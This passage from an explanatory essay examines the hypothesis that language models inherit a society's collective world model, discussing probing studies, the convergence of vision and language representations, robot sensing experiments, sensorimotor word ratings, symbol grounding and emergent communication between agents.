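| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

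These results are for the largest model, and smaller ones generally did worse. On the harder test, the results for dates were almost unchanged. The error for places worldwide more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as weak evidence that the model has its own map.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* how such maps can arise from simple statistics. How often the names of two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart the months are, and the same is true of years and US states. They prove that a program that learns only from these pair counts will arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curve. Both simple word vectors and large language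 models show the predicted shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to musical chords and objects in the night sky.

The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed every count of one month's name appearing near another's. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and they carried enough information to reconstruct the circle. This partly answers Taniguchi's question of how models learn patterns that people rarely write down. The example also shows a concrete ambiguity, because a mirror-image world would produce the same counts if they depend only on distance.

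None of this requires a society to have inferred anything collectively. Towns that are close together share roads, weather and local news, so people mention them together. An automatic log of train journeys would produce a similar map. Because Gurnee and Tegmark compared the models with true coordinates and dates, their results can't show whether the models represent the world itself or the world as people think of it.

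Colour is a better test because the wavelengths of light form a line from red to violet, and human vision makes the two ends look alike. Karkada and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange hues in a circle, which suggests that text encodes the world as people perceive it. That fits the collective hypothesis, but the circle would also appear if millions of people with similar eyes each described what they saw, without negotiating a shared model.

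### Convergence between text and images

If people put what they see into language, a model trained on text should come to resemble one trained on images. Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024 as the platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, images and texts are partial observations of one underlying reality, and models' internal representations converge on the structure of that reality as the models improve. Taniguchi and colleagues explain the convergence without a platonic ideal. Human language emerged from many people's observations, so they expect its structure to match what a vision model learns from direct observation.

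A common test uses about a thousand images with captions. For each pair, researchers list the ten images most similar to its image according to the vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to the language model. The score is the average fraction of pairs that appear in both lists, which would be about 0.01 by chance. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, Herbst and colleagues found a best score of 0.143 between a recent vision model and a recent language model. With cleaner captions that people had written to describe the images, scores rose above 0.3. Two vision models or two language models reach about 0.5.

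Researchers disagree about whether better language models match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that this trend no longer held for newer models. Herbst and colleagues retested it with 21 language models and found that the trend depends on the captions. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its match with vision models was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning did not correlate significantly with the match, so the match seems to be related more to knowledge of the world than to general ability.

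Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They find that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist however large the models become. This counts against a strong platonic hypothesis but is easier to reconcile with Taniguchi's, since people leave out much of what they see when they describe it.

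The convergence that does exist doesn't help us choose between the collective hypothesis and the simpler view. If text and photographs both carry information about the same world, models trained on them should partly agree however the text was produced. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the structure the two kinds of model share also reflects human judgments. That doesn't establish that the structure came from humans, because the vision models learned it from images without language.

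*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by matching the representations of two related inputs, such as two views of one scene. It proves that networks trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data show the same world and the paired inputs relate the same states of it. Next-token prediction doesn't pair inputs in this way. In the experiments, a text encoder with 109 million parameters matched vision models more closely than language models did, although the language models were 660 times its size and were trained on over a hundred times as much text. Text may therefore contain considerably more of this shared structure than next-token prediction recovers.

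## What follows for abilities, limits, embodiment and symbol grounding

If a language model inherits what a society has put into its language, it should know something about nearly everything people talk about. A midwife, a sailor and a glassblower each learn things through their bodies that the other two never will. Once all three write about their work in a common vocabulary, a model can learn from their writing without having done the work.

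A simpler view, that language models know facts because people wrote them down, predicts the same breadth of knowledge. The two views' predictions differ more for things people rarely state outright, and Taniguchi's group has studied one such case in robotics.

### Using words to read a sensor

Some robot grippers carry a proximity sensor, which shines infrared light at an object and measures how much comes back. The sensor's current is I = α(d + d₀)⁻ⁿ, where d is the distance, α is the object's reflectance, and d₀ and n are sensor constants. If the robot assumes too high a reflectance, it overestimates the distance and presses into the object.

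Osada, Garcia Ricardez and colleagues (2024), in *Reflectance Estimation for Proximity Sensing by Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a language model could estimate an object's reflectance from its name. They measured the reflectance of 54 objects on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the names and reflectances of 40 objects, then asked for estimates for the other 14 from their names alone. They prompted the models to reason from each object's likely surface.

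GPT-4's average error was 0.147, while three networks trained only on images had errors between 0.178 and 0.249. The lowest error, 0.118, came from a version of CLIP that was given photographs of the objects but had been trained on captioned pictures.

GPT-4 had also learned from images, so the text-only GPT-3.5 is the fairer test of what language contains. GPT-3.5's error was 0.199, slightly worse than the 0.184 of an image-only network whose estimates stayed close to the average. GPT-4's estimates also improved gripping only a little. With them, the gripper pressed on objects with an average force of 2.21 newtons, compared with 2.50 when the researchers set every reflectance to 0.5. The forces varied so much that this difference could easily be chance.

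People can't see infrared light, so they can't have put their impressions of it into words. The models seem to have reasoned from materials. When GPT took "coffee" to mean a plastic bottle of coffee, for example, it gave a reflectance suited to plastic. The models got the links between objects and materials from language and the scale from the 40 measurements.

Robots already use language to talk to people, to plan and to look up common sense. In *Collective Predictive Coding and World Models in LLMs*, Taniguchi adds a fourth use, regularising internal representations. In the CPC model, a word gives the robot a prior over its internal states, so a robot that knows it is reaching for a marble has fewer possibilities to consider when it interprets its sensor readings. But Osada and colleagues acknowledge that "bottle" covers many different bottles, so a robot that relies on the word may miss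 differences that affect its grip.

### What people seldom put into words

The hypothesis also implies limits, although Taniguchi and his coauthors don't derive them. A model can learn from text only what people encode in it. People leave out what a listener can already see, and they struggle to describe many of their skills, such as tapping an egg just hard enough to crack it. Some unspoken knowledge still leaves traces in text, as the circles of months and colours show. A text-trained model should therefore be weakest on experience that people don't describe and that doesn't affect what they say. It should do better on feelings, which people often discuss, than on movement.

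Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales cover qualities such as how good or bad a thing is and how easy it is to picture. The other eleven cover how much people experience it through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. The models received the same instructions as the human raters.

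The figures below come from the study's first version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023). They are rank correlations with the average human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad it is | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| How easy it is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
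| Experience through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the 7 non-sensorimotor scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the 11 sensory and motor scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The medians fit the prediction. So does Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary of the published results, which reports that models resembled people most on the non-sensorimotor scales, less on the sensory scales and least on the movement scales.

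Learning from images seems to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight in human ratings, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 scales. But the two models also differed in other ways that OpenAI did not disclose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. The published study also found that GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images, resembled people more than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM did, though all four models are now old.

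The results for taste complicate this explanation. GPT-4's taste ratings matched individual people's ratings as closely as people's ratings matched one another, but GPT-3.5's did not. In the human ratings, taste is only weakly related to sight, so images probably don't account for the improvement. More likely, the information was already in text and GPT-3.5 had failed to recover it. A low score from one model therefore can't show that language lacks the information.

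Later work also suggests that some of these gaps can be closed. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance on this kind of task. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can identify which words people associate with their legs, not that it could control a leg.

People learn abstract words like "justice" largely through language, so a text-trained model should do well on them. Yet GPT-4's median correlation in the 2023 version was lower for the more abstract half of the words (0.56) than for the more concrete half (0.65). *The Grounding Gap* (2026) concludes that language models anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people. Either abstract concepts depend more on unspoken experience than they seem to, or something other than missing experience limits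 the models.

Taniguchi and his coauthors also cite a 2024 study in which Wang and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable at predicting how actions change the state of a text-based game. Taniguchi's team thinks such results suggest that the internal models of language models are brittle or fundamentally different from those of embodied agents. GPT-4 is far behind today's best models, so the study provides little evidence about what they can do. Missing sensory experience is also not an obvious explanation, because everything in a text game is already in words. The failures may instead mean that training did not extract all the information language contains. For robots, engineers can also train a simulator on data other than text. V-JEPA 2, for example, learns from video and can plan a robot's actions.

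The paper itself lists different limitations: direct evidence for the hypothesis remains limited, the framework doesn't fully address pragmatics (how people use language in context, for example to hint or to be polite), and it may not capture how language changes over generations.

### Whether a model can exceed the collective

If the hypothesis is right, a model can easily know more than any one person, because no one has read everything. It is less obvious whether it can know more than everyone put together. The data processing inequality limits how much the model can learn about people's internal representations, but it doesn't stop the model from working out consequences that nobody has noticed. For example, if one report says that a mould grows only in damp wood and another says that a certain beetle eats only that mould, a reader of both can infer where to look for the beetle, even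 if neither author could.

Mathematics is the clearest case. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and computers checked the proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, regardless of what anyone has written about the theorem. A system can propose many proofs, discard those the checker rejects, and build on or train on the rest.

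Taniguchi's chain from people's internal representations through text to the model doesn't include this feedback. It may explain where the system got its mathematical concepts and its sense of which steps are worth trying, but it doesn't explain the new theorem. A defender could extend CPC, as Taniguchi has already done for science, and treat the AI system as another member of the collective. The theory would then describe how a society and its machines learn together, and would no longer explain the machine's knowledge as a copy of what people had already encoded.

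Outside feedback is easy to get in mathematics because a computer can provide it. Nobody has a program that can tell whether a soup needs more lemon, so to become better than human cooks, a system would need people to taste its soups or sensors to measure them.

### What a model's "cat" and "sour" are about

The symbol grounding problem combines several questions, and the hypothesis answers some better than others. One is whether a model relates "cat" to "kitten", "dog" and "purr" as people do. Another is whether "cat" refers to cats when the model uses the word. A third is whether the model understands the word.

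Taniguchi claims only that a model recovers the relations between concepts, and that it therefore appears to understand the world.

Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, thinks this leaves out what matters. His *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* distinguishes two ways for a word to gain its connection to the world. In direct grounding, a learner finds out by trial and error which features distinguish one kind of thing from another, and so what to do with each. A child learns what is sour by tasting lemons and sweets and discovering which to spit out. In indirect grounding, the learner builds on words that are already grounded. Someone who knows "brown", "pod" and "sour" can read that a tamarind is a brown pod with sour pulp, and then find one at a market.

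Harnad suggests that as few as a thousand directly grounded words could be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A language model has none, so it can't ground other words through definitions. Harnad says it is "cheating" by finding patterns in text from people whose words are grounded. The model can still teach a person what a tamarind is, because only the learner's words need to be grounded.

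Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) that language models circumvent the grounding problem. As Harnad describes their framework, people have a link to the world through experience, while models work on content about the world. A model can then produce true sentences about cats without having its own link to any cat. Harnad agrees that models lack grounding but thinks that experience is too weak a requirement. In his view, grounding requires the ability to interact with cats as well as to see and name them.

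The best argument for inherited grounding is that people can refer to things they can't identify themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but argued in the 1970s that the two words still referred to different trees when he used them, because other speakers could tell the trees apart. By the same reasoning, "cat" in a model's output refers to cats because the model learned the word from people who had encountered them. This also answers the relabelling objection. If two worlds produced identical text, the model's words would be about the world its training text came from, even though the text's statistics could not distinguish the two.

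In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) read the collective world model hypothesis as a claim that models inherit indirect grounding from speakers. But words can inherit reference without anything the hypothesis describes. "Cat" in a printed book refers to cats, although the book has no internal representations. Putnam, who could refer to elms without being able to tell them from beeches, also had a body, thousands of directly grounded words and the intention to use "elm" as other people do. Whether a model has anything like that intention is a separate question.

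A model can inherit from text the knowledge that lemons and vinegar are sour, that milk turns sour with age, and that people pull a face when they taste something sour. Language can convey a good deal about a sense that someone lacks. Xu and colleagues note, for example, that people born blind understand colour words much as sighted people do. But a person who knows what "sour" means can also taste a glass of milk and pour it away if it has turned. A text-only model can't apply the word to that milk unless someone describes the milk first. A robot with an acidity sensor could learn to apply it without a description, and would then meet part of Harnad's requirement without tasting anything as people do.

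Recent experiments have begun to add such links. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts of children's conversations with notes about the scene. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the scene and one for speech, so the models had to learn the connection between a book in the scene and the spoken word "book". The models learned to assign the spoken word a higher probability when the matching object was in the scene, and simple counts of which tokens occurred together could not fully explain this. The results were similar when photographs replaced the notes. The models trained with notes only connected one set of symbols to another, while those trained with photographs connected words to images but still couldn't act on anything.

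Sendra-Arranz and colleagues had groups of AI agents invent names for computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts that have no name in any human language. Pairs of agents looked at the same picture, compared names and learned whether the names matched. Groups of every size tested, up to 20 agents, reached at least 95 per cent consensus. Two agents naming three pictures needed about 16 rounds on average, and 20 agents naming ten pictures needed about 4,570. The agents processed the pictures with CLIP, which was trained on captions written by people, so even their new words were partly based on human language.

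Whether a model understands "sour" depends on what understanding requires. Text can't provide understanding if that requires knowing how sourness tastes, but a model can have much of it if it requires using the word correctly and drawing the right conclusions. The collective world model hypothesis is compatible with either standard, so it doesn't settle the question. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically disqualify language models as models of the human mind, and that researchers should look for measurable differences in behaviour.

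### Why bodies still matter

Taniguchi's explanation of how a machine without a body can know about the world depends on people having bodies. If nobody had ever tasted anything, the word "sour" would have no experience to encode. Acting in the world, such as catching a ball, also takes a body.

Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues (2025), in *System 0/1/2/3*, set out how these parts of intelligence fit together. They extend a well-known distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) with a faster level and a slower one:

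- **System 0** is the physics of the body. A well-designed walking machine can go down a slope without a motor or a computer, and a soft gripper adapts to an object's shape by bending.
- **System 1** is fast, intuitive thought. In AI, they associate it with world models of the Type 1 kind.
- **System 2** is slow, deliberate thought, which they associate with language models.
- **System 3** is the collective process by which a society forms and changes its language, norms and institutions.

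On this account, a language model that controls a robot provides only part of what the robot needs, because it has learned from the products of System 3, while limbs and fast reactions have to come from elsewhere. Taniguchi and colleagues also expect an agent's body to influence the language it forms, so robots with unfamiliar bodies might develop linguistic structures of their own. Human language would then be an imperfect guide for them. A robot that senses infrared, for example, might benefit from separate words for two black plastics that look identical to people. The framework is theoretical, and Taniguchi and colleagues say it still needs empirical validation.

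The 2025 paper on language models predicts more specifically that if agents with similar bodies form a language in the same environment, that language should give each agent a good prior for its own world model. The agent should then learn faster both to predict its surroundings and to act in them. For example, a newcomer who learns the local word for thin ice would fall fewer times before learning where to walk. According to the paper, this prediction still needs evidence.

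The closest experiment is in *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025). Two simulated agents had to jointly move a point along a star-shaped curve. One agent saw the point's horizontal position clearly but its vertical position only roughly or not at all, and the reverse was true for the other. Each agent controlled movement along a diagonal, so its actions changed both the horizontal and vertical positions.

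The agents learned to predict their own observations while exchanging two-number messages. Training encouraged them to send similar messages at the same moment. The researchers compared them with agents that learned separately and with a pair whose messages came from a network with access to both agents' internal states.

When both agents could see everything, communication made little difference. When their views were limited, the connected pair traced the curve best, the agents that exchanged messages came second, and the separate agents came last. The advantage over separate agents grew as the views became more limited. The distances between messages also matched the distances between the point's true positions more closely than in either comparison group. The messages thus came to encode the whole situation although each agent saw only part of it, and Taniguchi thinks language does the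 same on a larger scale.

Nomura and colleagues also stopped the agents from exchanging messages after training. This clearly hurt performance only when each agent was completely blind to one direction. When the agents had milder limits on what they could see, some of the benefit may therefore have come from how shared messages shaped their internal representations during training, which would fit Taniguchi's idea of language as a regulariser.

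But the experiment didn't test whether a language speeds up learning. All the agents trained for the same number of passes through the data, and they learned their movements by copying 2,000 expert demonstrations instead of through trial and error. To test the prediction, researchers would have to give an established language to a new agent and measure how much less experience it needs than an agent without one. They would also have to compare that language with one formed by agents with different bodies, since the prediction depends on the bodies being alike.
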